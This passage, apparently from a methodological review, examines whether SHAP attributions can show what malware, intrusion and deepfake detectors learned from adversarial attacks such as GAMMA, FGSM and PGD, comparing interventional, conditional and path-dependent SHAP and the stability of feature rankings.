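The same thing happens in other kinds of detector, sometimes to a greater degree. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, studied a neural network that flags malicious traffic among internet-connected devices such as sensors and household appliances. Its training data came from a test network of 105 devices and included ordinary traffic and intrusions such as attempts to overload a server, but no traffic altered to evade a detector.

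The researchers then altered test traffic with three methods and ranked the 39 features again. The time between packets ranked 33rd on unaltered traffic, with a SHAP value of 0.0011 on a scale where the top feature has 1. It ranked second, with 0.4972, on traffic altered with FGSM, which shares its name and basic idea with the malware attack but here edits the features directly. It ranked fourth, with 0.2682, on traffic altered with PGD. A feature called "Number" stayed first throughout.

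The linear formula suggests one way the ranking can change while the network stays the same. FGSM moves every feature up or down by the same amount. If a feature hardly varies in normal traffic, $x_i - \mu_i$ is close to zero, so its SHAP value is small even if its weight is large. Once FGSM has moved the feature, the large weight shows up in the SHAP value. The time between packets may be such a feature, but a neural network is not linear, and the published rankings are not enough to tell.

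Some of the shifts look specific to one method. The feature for Telnet, an old protocol for remote access, rose from 37th to 10th place under PGD but only to 33rd under FGSM. The detector had trained on neither method, so it could not have learned in training to treat Telnet as a mark of PGD, though the same shift in a detector trained on PGD samples might be read that way.

The columns for FGSM and the third method, DeepFool, are identical for all 39 features, so the comparison effectively covers only two methods. This is probably a mistake in the table. The two sets of samples can't have been the same, because 52 of the FGSM samples and 96 of the DeepFool samples went undetected in a later test in the same study.

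In that later test, Sharma and colleagues used the shifts to detect altered inputs. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and does so badly when the input is unfamiliar, on the SHAP values of unaltered traffic, and treated large reproduction errors as a sign of alteration. The method wrongly flagged 45 of 10,000 unaltered inputs. Out of 10,000 altered inputs for each attack, it missed 52 for FGSM, 96 for DeepFool and none for PGD. A separately trained autoencoder can therefore use SHAP values to detect altered inputs even though the detector being explained has learned nothing about alteration.

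### When the top features match what the attack changed

Researchers often treat a match between the top features and the attacker's changes as confirmation. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, measured how often such a match occurs. They altered inputs to eight models until the models misclassified them, then checked whether the explanation showed each changed feature pushing towards the wrong label or the right one.

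They called a sample highly correlated if more than half of the changed features pushed towards the wrong label. Suppose an attack changes ten features of a malware sample, and four push the score towards "harmless" while six push it towards "harmful". The sample still evades the detector if the four outweigh the six, but it counts as having low correlation. The measure ignores how strongly each feature pushes, so low correlation doesn't mean the changes failed to cause the evasion. For any one altered input, they must have caused it, since nothing else in it changed.

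On average across the eight models, 45% of the samples had low correlation. The average conceals a large split:

| Inputs | Models | Highly correlated samples | Changed features that pushed towards the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what Windows programs did when run | 5 | 33% to 67% | 33% to 61% |
| EMBER features | 2 | 95% and 97% | 7% and 5% |
| Images of handwritten digits | 1 | 44% | 49% |

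The 45% figure is a poor guide to static malware detectors, for which a match was nearly universal. Amich and Eshete used SHAP only for the digit images and LIME for the malware models, so the figure is also not a finding about SHAP and malware. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the detector's outputs on variations of the input. Amich and Eshete also altered rows of features without building working programs from them.

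Even so, the two EMBER models are directly relevant to EXE-scanner. The attack came after training, so the models couldn't have learned anything from it, yet the explanations for about 95% of the samples agreed with what the attacker had changed. The changed features made the malware look harmless to the models, whereas a learned mark of the attack would make it look malicious. A ranking by absolute SHAP values would hide that difference.

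### What the detector learned from GAMMA

Finding out what training on an attack does requires comparing detectors trained with and without it. The Bari researchers made this comparison in a second experiment, using their own collection of 13,494 goodware and 13,541 malware files. They split the collection into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. Each time, they trained one detector on the original files and another on the same files plus adversarial samples made from the training malware.

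Training on GAMMA samples reduced the number of adversarial samples from that attack that the detector missed from 75 to 2. Training on Extend DOS samples also reduced the misses for that attack, but training on Full DOS, Shift or FGSM samples didn't help against those attacks.

The researchers then computed SHAP values for 72 GAMMA samples that the first detector had missed and the second had caught. High values of two features, "section_689" and "import_1252", had become more important. The researchers took this to mean that these features helped the second detector recognise malicious behaviour.

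We can tell what the feature "section_689" measures from its position, though not from its name. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* gives the order of the EMBER feature groups, and *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) gives their sizes. Five groups come before the section properties: the byte histogram (256 features), byte entropy (256), text statistics (104), general information (10) and the header (62). These total 688 features, so feature 689 is the first in the section group if the numbering starts at one.

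Another feature in the Bari results, "string_513", confirms that the numbering starts at one. Its value is 1,340 in one file and ranges from 52 to 18,190 across the 72. With numbering from one, it is the first text feature, which is the number of text strings in the column names listed in *On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* (2022). The values are plausible for a count. If the numbering started at zero, the feature would be the average length of the strings, and an average of 1,340 characters would be very strange.

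The first feature in the section group, "section_689", appears to be the number of sections. It ranges from 3 to 40 across the 72 files and is 13 in the one file that the researchers examined individually. These are plausible section counts for programs to which GAMMA has added sections. The number of sections also belongs at position 689 in the 2,381-feature version of EMBER. Elastic, which maintains the EMBER code, ties that version to release 0.9.0 of the file parser LIEF, the release the Bari researchers used. The larger feature set from Joyce and colleagues has a different layout.

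So the feature that gained importance is very probably one that GAMMA raises directly. Kozak and colleagues also found the section count distinctive for GAMMA, and they called it an artefact of the attack. The Bari researchers interpreted what is apparently the same measurement as a sign of malicious behaviour.

The ranking doesn't show which interpretation is right, because all 72 files are both malicious and altered by GAMMA. The section count would have a large positive SHAP value in these files whether the detector had learned that malware tends to have many sections or had learned to spot GAMMA. The two interpretations imply different predictions only for other files, such as unmodified malware with many sections or harmless programs with added sections.

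The choice of files also made it likely that some feature would gain importance. The researchers selected files that the first detector scored too low to flag and the second scored high enough to flag. A file's SHAP values sum to its score minus the base value, so unless the base value rose by as much as the scores did, at least one feature had to gain credit. It is more interesting that the section count was among the features that gained. This would be more convincing if the second detector's decisions on unmodified malware showed no such gain, but the researchers didn't explain its decisions on unmodified files.

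The 72 files are also a small and unusual part of the GAMMA samples. If the test covered all 6,857 samples in the thesis, the detector that had never trained on GAMMA missed only 1.1% of them. Most GAMMA samples can therefore be caught without whatever the second detector learned about section counts. The first detector may have had easier cues, because all the goodware in the collection dates from 2017 and 2018 and all the malware from 2021 to 2023.

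### More malware in training, more alarms

Adding adversarial samples to the training data also increases the share of malware, a side effect unrelated to traces. In the Bari experiment, two thirds of the collection is about 9,000 goodware and 9,000 malware files. Adding two thirds of the GAMMA samples, about 4,600 files, raises the share of malware from 50% to about 60%. A detector trained on such data will tend to give higher scores to all files, including goodware.

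The false positive rate on the original files rose after adversarial training with each of the five attacks. Full DOS samples have almost the same EMBER features as their originals, so adding them to the training data is much like adding a second copy of some of the malware. The detector still flagged more goodware after this training, even though the attack left hardly any trace to learn. Some of the change after training on GAMMA is therefore likely to come from the extra malware rather than from anything particular to GAMMA.

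The SHAP comparison is harder to interpret if the second detector is quicker to flag files of every kind, because features that already indicated malware can then gain credit in both GAMMA samples and ordinary malware. Retraining can also change how a detector uses its features. High values of "byte_509", a byte-entropy feature, pushed the first detector towards "malware", while low values did so in the second. The second detector may have learned this reversal from GAMMA, or such differences may appear whenever someone retrains a tree model on changed data. Training each version several times would help to distinguish these explanations.

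### A separate detector for each attack

Research on fake speech has the reverse difficulty, because it has changed the detector along with the attack. In *Explainable deepfake and spoofing detection*, Ge, Todisco and Evans (2022) studied detectors that classify recordings as real or artificial speech. They used six attacks, four that turn text into speech and two that make one person's voice sound like another's. For each attack, they trained detectors on real speech and on recordings from that attack alone.

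They did this with two kinds of neural network, one that took the raw sound wave as input and one that took a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. They then computed SHAP values for 100 recordings from each attack and looked for patterns among the highest 0.2% of values, also guided by some informal listening.

The patterns differed between attacks. For the three text-to-speech attacks that generate speech with a neural network, the sound-wave detectors relied mainly on vowels. For the fourth, which joins pieces of recorded speech, the detector relied more on quiet passages and on the points where speech starts and stops.

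The patterns also differed between the two kinds of network. For the first attack, the sound-wave detector relied on vowels, while the spectrogram detector often relied on the first half second of the recording. Ge and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram detector may do this because the fake recordings begin with a shorter silence than the real ones. The shorter silence would then be a feature of the dataset, but perhaps not one that the speech generator has to produce.

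The researchers aimed to describe the attacks, which concerns claim 1, and training a separate detector for each attack suits that aim. A detector that has to recognise only one attack is more likely to use whatever is unique to that attack. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the traces from the behaviour of the detectors that found them.

A single detector trained on all six attacks might learn one rule that covers several of them, so the results don't show that it would learn six. The spectrogram detectors relied on low frequencies for most of the attacks, and the researchers suggest that such similarities help explain why detectors trained on a few speech generators can also catch others.

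Changing the detector can change the explanation even when the input stays the same. In an earlier study, *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Spoofing and Deepfake Detection*, Ge, Patino and colleagues (2021) gave the same recording to two detectors. One relied mostly on the stretches without speech and the other on the speech itself. The detectors differed in both their design and how they prepared their inputs, so we can't tell from this example which difference was responsible. But if both the detector and the attack change, a new explanation could be due to either.

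### Four numbers instead of one

A researcher can isolate what a detector learned from an attack by changing the training data and the test files separately. The researcher trains two detectors, one with the attack and one without, and prepares two versions of each test file, one with the trace and one without. They then compute SHAP values for all four combinations, using the same background data each time.

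The table gives invented averages for the SHAP value of the section count, with positive numbers pointing towards "harmful".

| Detector | Original malware | Same malware with added sections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the attack | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.15 |
| Trained with the attack | 0.06 | 0.45 | +0.39 |

The section count gains 0.15 even in the detector that never trained on the attack, so only the remaining 0.24 (0.39 minus 0.15) could reflect something learned from the attack samples. The 0.45 alone therefore doesn't show that the detector had learned to recognise the attack by its sections.

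The linear model shows why subtracting twice works. Let $w$ be the feature's weight in the detector trained without the attack and $w'$ its weight in the other one, and let the attack raise the feature by $\Delta$. Adding the trace changes the SHAP value by $w\Delta$ in the first detector and by $w'\Delta$ in the second. The difference is

$$w'\Delta - w\Delta = (w' - w)\Delta$$

The file's original value and the background average cancel out, leaving the change in the weight multiplied by the size of the trace. The cancellation is not exact in a tree model, but the comparison still removes the part of the ranking shift that the files alone would have produced.

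All four numbers are necessary. The first Bari experiment compared original and altered files in one detector, like the top row of the table. The second compared two other detectors on altered files only, like the column for added sections. In the invented example, that column shows a rise from 0.20 to 0.45, which looks like a response learned from the attack. But if the detector trained with the attack had a value of 0.30 for the original malware instead of 0.06, adding sections would raise the value by 0.15 in both detectors. Training would then have made the section count more important for malware in general, with no extra response to the attack. The column for added sections would be the same in both cases, so it could not distinguish them.

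The detectors should differ only in whether their training data contains the attack's trace. For every adversarial sample in one training set, the other should contain an extra copy of the original malware, so that both have the same share of harmful files. The researcher should also train each version several times with different random settings. If two detectors trained on identical data often differ by 0.2, a result of 0.24 from a single pair is weak evidence that the trace had an effect.

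A clear result would support claim 3 for the section count, but it would not show that the detector needs the extra sections to catch the malware (claim 4). A result of zero would not rule out that the detector had learned the attack through other features, since GAMMA also changes file size, byte counts and text statistics. The researcher would have to repeat the calculation for those features.

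Even a clear result would not settle the disagreement over "section_689". A detector might learn from GAMMA samples that having many sections is suspicious, and this might be useful if few harmless programs have that many. The table can't show whether it is a shortcut, because that depends on how the detector treats harmless programs with the same trace, and all four numbers come from malware.

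## Can SHAP credit a feature that the detector does not use?

The comparison of four SHAP values relies on the section count getting credit only if the detector uses it. Whether this is true depends on how SHAP fills in missing features. The interventional and conditional versions can give different results for the same detector and file.

### Two ways to fill the blanks

Let $x_S$ be the file's values for the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ the features treated as missing. Interventional SHAP keeps the known values and draws the rest from background files, regardless of whether they fit together:

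$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Conditional SHAP averages only over files that agree with the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Suppose a file has 40 sections and its size is treated as missing. Interventional SHAP pairs the 40 sections with the size of a random background file, which may be tiny. Conditional SHAP uses the sizes of files that have 40 sections, which tend to be large.

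*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the interventional and conditional versions as answers to different questions. The interventional version measures how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value. The conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes when someone observes the feature's value. The two agree in general only if the features are independent.

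### Credit for an ignored feature

A hypothetical detector uses only a file's timestamp, scoring the file 0.9 if the timestamp is typical of a certain malware collection and 0.1 otherwise. It also receives the section count but ignores it. Half of the background files are goodware and half are adversarial samples from an attack that adds sections. All the adversarial samples have the typical timestamp and many sections, and none of the goodware has either. EXE-scanner's training data had a similar structure, since all the harmful files were altered files from a single repository.

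Let $B$ be the timestamp, $g(B)$ the score and $R$ the section count. Averaged over the two orders, the SHAP value of the section count is

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{R\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{B,R\}) - v(\{B\})\bigr]$$

The second bracket is zero, because the timestamp alone settles the score. Under conditional SHAP, the first bracket compares the average score of files with this section count to the average score of all files:

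$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R=r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

Mohseni and colleagues derive this formula for malware detectors. For one of the adversarial samples, having many sections implies having the typical timestamp, so the first average is 0.9, while the average over all files is 0.5. The section count therefore gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.5) = 0.2$, and the timestamp gets the remaining 0.2 of the difference between the file's score and the average.

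Adding or removing sections would never change this detector's score, yet the section count ties for first place in the ranking. Because the attack also changed the section count, a researcher could easily but wrongly conclude that the detector depends on the attack's trace (claim 2). The match between the ranking and the attack doesn't support that conclusion, because section counts predict timestamps in these data only as a result of the attack.

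Interventional SHAP avoids this mistake because it draws the timestamp from the background data regardless of the section count. This makes $v(\{R\})$ equal to 0.5, the same as $v(\varnothing)$, so the section count gets zero credit and the timestamp gets the full 0.4.

The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with the features that the model used, and this reduced the credit those features got. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit.

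### How near-copies share credit

If several features carry the same information, conditional SHAP divides the credit among them. Suppose that any one of $m$ features reveals the values of all the others, and that the detector uses only one of them. Whatever order the features are added in, the first one reveals the score and the rest add nothing. Each feature comes first in $1/m$ of the orders, so each gets $1/m$ of the credit. With four such features and a total credit of 0.4, the feature that the detector uses gets 0.1, and so does each of the three that it does not use.

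This can also change how a feature ranks against unrelated ones. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give a formula for the effect of adding an exact copy of a feature. The formula applies to the first invented detector and its file with both many sections and a suspicious import.

| Copies of the section count added | Section count | Each copy | Import |
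|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | – | 0.15 |
| One | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Two | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.175 |

One copy produces a three-way tie, and with two copies the import ranks first. The detector's scores are the same in all three rows. Adding up the credit for the section count and its copies restores the right order, although the total is not exactly the original 0.35.

Features that an attack changes together often carry some of the same information. For example, EMBER's byte histogram records each byte value as a share of all the bytes in the file. If an attack doubles a file's length by adding content, it halves the share of every byte value absent from that content. It also changes the file size, and usually the entropy and text statistics. A detector might use only one of these features, but conditional SHAP can spread the credit over dozens of them. The ranking then overstates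 how many parts of the attack's trace the detector uses, and it can make the trace as a whole look unimportant because each part gets little credit.

### Adding adversarial samples to the background

Conditional SHAP values can change when the background data change, even if the detector and the explained file stay the same. Suppose the background for the timestamp detector is 1,000 ordinary files. Half have the typical timestamp, and a tenth have many sections, regardless of timestamp. The researcher then adds 500 adversarial samples, all with the typical timestamp and many sections. The table gives the SHAP values for a file with both features.

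| Background data | Timestamp, conditional | Sections, conditional | Timestamp, interventional | Sections, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary files | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The same files plus 500 adversarial samples | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0 |

Including the adversarial samples raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.633 across all files, and from 0.5 to 0.833 among files with many sections. The formula then credits the section count with $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.833 - 0.633) = 0.10$. If a researcher used the smaller background for a detector trained without the attack and the larger one for a detector trained with it, the ignored section count would seem to have gained importance through training.

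Mohseni and colleagues prove that conditional SHAP can even reverse the sign of an ignored feature's value. Suppose that in another background dataset most files with many sections are harmless programs with other timestamps, so that their average score is 0.1, while the overall average is still 0.5. The section count now gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 - 0.5) = -0.2$. The same section count in the same file appears to point towards "harmful" with one dataset and "harmless" with the other. The direction of SHAP values helps to separate signs of an attack from its camouflage, but it is safe to use only if the values reflect how the detector works.

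### Files that do not exist

Interventional SHAP gives no credit to features the detector ignores, but it scores combinations of features that may not occur in any real program. Suppose zero bytes make up 60% of a file. Interventional SHAP might keep that figure and take the other 255 byte shares from a background file in which they add up to 90%, giving an impossible total of 150%. A tree-based detector will still produce a score, because it only compares each number with a threshold. That score may be unreliable because the detector was never trained on such inputs, but SHAP still includes it in the average it uses to assign credit.

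Mohseni and colleagues prove that the mixed inputs follow a different distribution from real files whenever the feature groups depend on one another. They conclude that no real program would show such combinations, but this doesn't follow, because a different distribution can still consist of possible files. Some mixtures are impossible, like the byte shares above, and others are merely absent from the data.

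Feature combinations that are absent from the background can be informative. In the earlier background, the typical timestamp and many sections always occur together. Three detectors could all give a file 0.9 if it has both and 0.1 if it has neither, and differ only in how they score files that have one without the other.

| Detector | Score with the timestamp only | Score with many sections only | Interventional values (timestamp, sections) | Conditional values (timestamp, sections) |
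|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the timestamp | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Uses the section count | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Uses both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Conditional SHAP gives these detectors the same feature attributions because they score every background file identically. Interventional SHAP can distinguish them because it also uses the combinations missing from the background. Both combinations exist in practice. A file with the timestamp but few sections could be unmodified malware, and one with many sections but another timestamp could be a harmless program with an unusual layout. A detector that recognises malware differs from one that recognises an attack in how it treats these files, and EXE-scanner's training set contained neither kind.

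Interventional SHAP averages the detector's outputs on rare files, which are informative, together with its outputs on impossible files, which are meaningless. EMBER's features are so tightly linked that many of the files could be impossible. People can also exploit this problem by building models whose behaviour on unrealistic inputs makes the attributions misleading.

### True to the model or true to the data

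Chen and colleagues call interventional SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data", and argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They support this with one experiment for each.

In the first, they trained a model on loan records to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking credited features that had little or no effect on the model's predictions.

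The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response that depended only on those, and trained a model that tends to use just a few features from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP did. Crediting features that the model ignored helped here because the aim was to learn about the genes, not the model. But the researchers got similar results from interventional SHAP after switching to a model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

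Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum make a stronger case for the interventional version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They distinguish a feature of an object in the world from the number entered into the model. Timestamps and section counts may be related in the world, but the score depends only on the numbers entered. Changing one of these numbers leaves the others as they were, so the effect of the change is an average over the usual values of the other inputs, without conditioning on the changed one. Interventional SHAP computes this average, which requires no theory of how the features are related in the world.

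Others disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work on risk management by Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional SHAP because unrealistic inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large SHAP values. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. They also say conditional SHAP can reveal indirect influence, such as when a lender's model uses a harmless-looking feature that stands in for a protected one. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to unify the two versions.

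The case for interventional SHAP seems stronger for attack-specific shortcuts. Claim 2 is about what would happen to the score if the trace features changed, which is much closer to the loan experiment than to the gene experiment. Conditional SHAP could show that a detector's scores are associated with an attack's trace, but a researcher can learn that more simply by comparing the scores of altered and unaltered files. Conditional SHAP is also hard to compute. Kumar and colleagues point out that an exact calculation with $d$ features needs $2^d$ conditional distributions, and few files in any collection will agree on more than a handful of 2,381 measurements. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists the need to model these distributions as a disadvantage. Errors in that modelling would then look like properties of the detector.

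Interventional SHAP gives zero to a feature that the detector never uses, but even when features are independent, it can credit a feature that makes no difference for the file in question, like the import that got +0.05 with the first invented detector. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions of yes-or-no features, a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction even gets a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. A feature is irrelevant in this sense if it appears in no minimal rule that guarantees the prediction.

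### What the usual software computes

The standard software for tree models offers interventional SHAP and a third version, called path-dependent. According to the SHAP library's documentation, its tree explainer uses the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. This has been the default since version 0.47. Another library, shapiq, uses the path-dependent version by default. Leaving out one setting can therefore change which version is used and what the SHAP values mean.

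The path-dependent version needs no background data because it uses the counts of training files stored in the trees. When it reaches a comparison on a known feature, it follows the branch that the file would take. When the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training files that went that way. For example, if 70% of the training files that reached a comparison had ten sections or fewer, the branch for those files gets a weight of 0.7.

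Path-dependent TreeSHAP was designed to approximate conditional SHAP, but its weights leave out much of the information that known features give about missing ones. Suppose the file size is known, the section count is missing, and a tree tests the section count first. The weight for "more than ten sections" is then the same for a large file as for a small one. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) describes this as a hidden assumption that the features are independent. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show that path-dependent TreeSHAP in general matches neither marginal nor conditional SHAP, even with very large datasets.

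They also show that it can depend on how a tree is built. They construct two trees that compute the same function of two features but test them in opposite orders. For 27% of the data, their figures give these SHAP values:

| Version of SHAP | Tree that tests feature 2 first | Tree that tests feature 1 first |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | −0.49 and −0.25 | −0.29 and −0.45 |
| Interventional | −0.40 and −0.35 | −0.40 and −0.35 |

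If the features were ranked by the absolute values in the path-dependent rows, feature 1 would come first for one tree and second for the other, although the trees give every input the same score. The two trees would be almost equally good by a training algorithm's criterion, so which one it builds could depend on chance.

Both versions still give exactly zero to a feature that no tree tests. A nonzero value from either version therefore proves that a tree-based detector has at least one comparison on that feature. Neither version could produce the timestamp detector's false credit for section counts.

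EXE-scanner is so large that most features that vary at all probably appear in some comparison in its trees, so a feature can easily count as used. How much each feature matters is harder to determine, and different versions of SHAP can give different results. Without knowing which version Kozak and colleagues used, readers can't tell whether the differences between their attack families come partly from the order of comparisons in the trees or from a particular set of background files.

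### Half the credit moved to the copies

Mohseni and colleagues tested for these problems in detectors of Windows malware. They trained boosted trees with two popular programs, LightGBM and XGBoost, on three datasets: EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS, a collection of Windows files from 2019 and 2020. All six detectors were accurate, with an area under the curve between 0.953 and 0.996. The area under the curve is the chance that a detector scores a random malware file above a random harmless one.

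In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the byte histogram, byte entropy and text statistics feature groups were clearly correlated with one another, and more weakly with the header and section groups. This supports the paper's main premise that one property of a file, such as packing, affects several groups together.

For EMBER-2024 they used a different measure, which captures how much information two feature groups together give about the prediction beyond what each gives alone. The highest values were about 0.20 bits, among groups such as the header, imports and data directories. The researchers take this as evidence that interventional SHAP creates unrealistic files, but the measure can be high even for independent features. For example, two coin flips are independent, and neither alone predicts whether the coins match, but together they determine it. Mixing flips from different pairs creates no impossible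 combinations. The measure therefore doesn't show that the groups in EMBER-2024 depend on one another, though they surely do, since they come from the same file layout.

In their main experiment, which used only EMBER-2018, Mohseni and colleagues tested how SHAP shares credit between identical features. They added exact copies of features and compared SHAP values before and after. When they copied 20 features once each, the originals' total credit in the LightGBM detector fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, and the copies received 2.262. The formula for conditional SHAP predicts a 50% loss, and the researchers describe their result as a close match.

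They then varied the number of added copies from 0 to 100. The results differed between the two programs:

| Detector | Average loss of original credit | Median loss | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 44.6% | 44.3% | Settled between 40% and 50% |
| XGBoost | 37.9% | 28.9% | Erratic: over 80% for some feature groups, while others gained credit |

Accuracy stayed the same throughout. Mohseni and colleagues say that they held the detectors fixed, and conclude that only the explanation changed.

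But the researchers' explanation of the results suggests that they probably retrained the detectors each time they added copies. They say the LightGBM pattern arises because further copies enter few or no splits (the comparisons in the trees), and the XGBoost pattern because of how that program breaks ties between identical features. Both happen during training, so a detector finished before the copies existed would have no splits on them. Without retraining, checking that accuracy stayed the same would also be pointless, since columns that a detector ignores can't affect its accuracy.

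The copies got about 10% more credit than the originals, which also suggests that the trees were trained with both available. Exact conditional SHAP must give a feature and its copy equal credit, because both carry the same information. Interventional or path-dependent SHAP, applied to an unchanged detector, would have given the copies none. However, errors in estimating conditional SHAP could also produce unequal credit, and the study doesn't state which version of SHAP it used.

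If the detectors were retrained, they did use the copies, and SHAP was right to give them credit. Retraining would also explain the 49.5%. When two columns are identical, a comparison on either one improves the model equally, so the training program has to pick one. If it picks each about half the time, each gets about half the credit, even under interventional SHAP. The match with the formula for conditional SHAP would then be a coincidence, and LightGBM and XGBoost would differ because they choose differently among equally good features.

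The researchers could test the explanation method alone by training a detector on the original features, adding copies that the detector does not use, and computing both versions of SHAP. The interventional version should give the copies zero credit, and an accurate conditional version should give them half.

The experiment is still relevant to attack families if the detectors were retrained. An attack that adds sections also changes file size, byte shares and text statistics, so a detector can learn to recognise the altered files from any of these features. One detector may rely on the section count and another on file size, and both may catch the same samples. A faithful SHAP ranking would then show which feature each detector happened to rely on. The section count could rank low in a detector that still recognises the attack's trace through file size.

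## How much of a ranking survives a change of sample, setting or method?

A feature ranking depends on the set of files, the trained detector and the explanation method used to produce it. Changing any of these would move some features up or down the ranking. A list of top features doesn't show which ones would move, so it helps to treat the ranking as an estimate with a margin of error.

### How many files a ranking needs

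A feature's average absolute SHAP value over an attack family is calculated from a sample of files. Other files altered by the same attack would give slightly different averages, and features with similar averages could swap places in the ranking.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for whether the order of the top features could be due to chance. They also estimate how many observations it takes to confirm that feature $i$ ranks above feature $j$:

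$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2 (\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

Here $\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\phi_j$ are the two averages, $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations across observations, and $z$ is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. The formula treats the two averages as independent.

Suppose the features in 20th and 21st place have averages of 0.050 and 0.048, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Confirming their order would take about 4,800 files, but about 190 would be enough if the gap between the averages were 0.010.

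The main test set in the revised EXE-scanner study has 14,393 adversarial samples from eleven attack settings, about 1,300 per setting. The Bari researchers explained 72 GAMMA samples. With 72 files, the gap in this example would have to be at least 0.016, about a third of the 20th feature's average. In a top-20 list from so few files, the first few places may be right and the last few close to arbitrary.

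Goldwasser and Hooker offer two kinds of test. One confirms ranks one at a time from the top until it fails. The other checks only whether the right features are in the top group, in any order, which is usually what matters for a top-20 list. They tried the tests on neural networks, with 30 inputs from each of five datasets. In German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level. The uncertainty there came from estimating SHAP values by random sampling, but the same tests work for averages over files.

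### A bootstrap interval for a rank

The bootstrap estimates the margin of error by drawing new samples from the existing one. For a feature's rank within an attack family, it works like this:

1. Compute the SHAP values of all the altered files once, and store them in a table with a row for each file and a column for each feature.
2. Draw original programs at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the real sample. Some will appear several times and others not at all. Include every altered version of each program drawn.
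3. Average the absolute values in each column and rank the features.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of a feature's ranks is its interval.

If the section count's rank interval runs from 2nd to 5th, that feature clearly belongs in the top 20. A byte-frequency feature that came 15th in the published list may not belong in the top 20 if its interval runs from 9th to 60th.

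Step 2 draws programs instead of altered files because Kozak and colleagues made several altered files from each program on average, and files made from the same program are not independent. Treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow. Programs from the same malware family are not independent either, so it may be better to draw whole families.

The bootstrap is less reliable when a feature's average comes from only a few files. A draw of $n$ files misses any particular file with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$, or about 37%, so a feature whose whole average comes from one file will fall to zero in about 37% of draws. *From Stochastic to Stable* (2026) reports a similar problem in ranking websites by how often AI search tools cite them. For sites with about 5 to 20 citations, the intervals looked stable although the underlying distributions were still lopsided.

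This interval describes one finished detector. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) addresses the harder problem of constructing intervals for the underlying relationship in the data, which a model only approximates. Simply averaging a fitted model's SHAP values generally gives biased estimates for this problem, and the paper derives corrections. Claim 2, that the detector's output depends on the trace, is about a particular detector, so it doesn't need these corrections. Claim 3, that the dependence came from training on the attack, requires looking at more than one trained detector.

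### Training the detector again

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 boosted-tree models on the same breast tumour data, changing only the random seed. They compared the SHAP order of all 435 pairs of features on a fixed test set and called a pair unstable if its order reversed in more than 10% of comparisons between models. They found that 23% of the pairs were unstable, rising to 37% when the training and test sets also varied with the seed.

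Correlation alone did not make the ranking of two features unstable. Two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped places in 48% of comparisons, which is close to chance. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance swapped in only 2%. In a consumer loan dataset, no pair was unstable, although several features were correlated.

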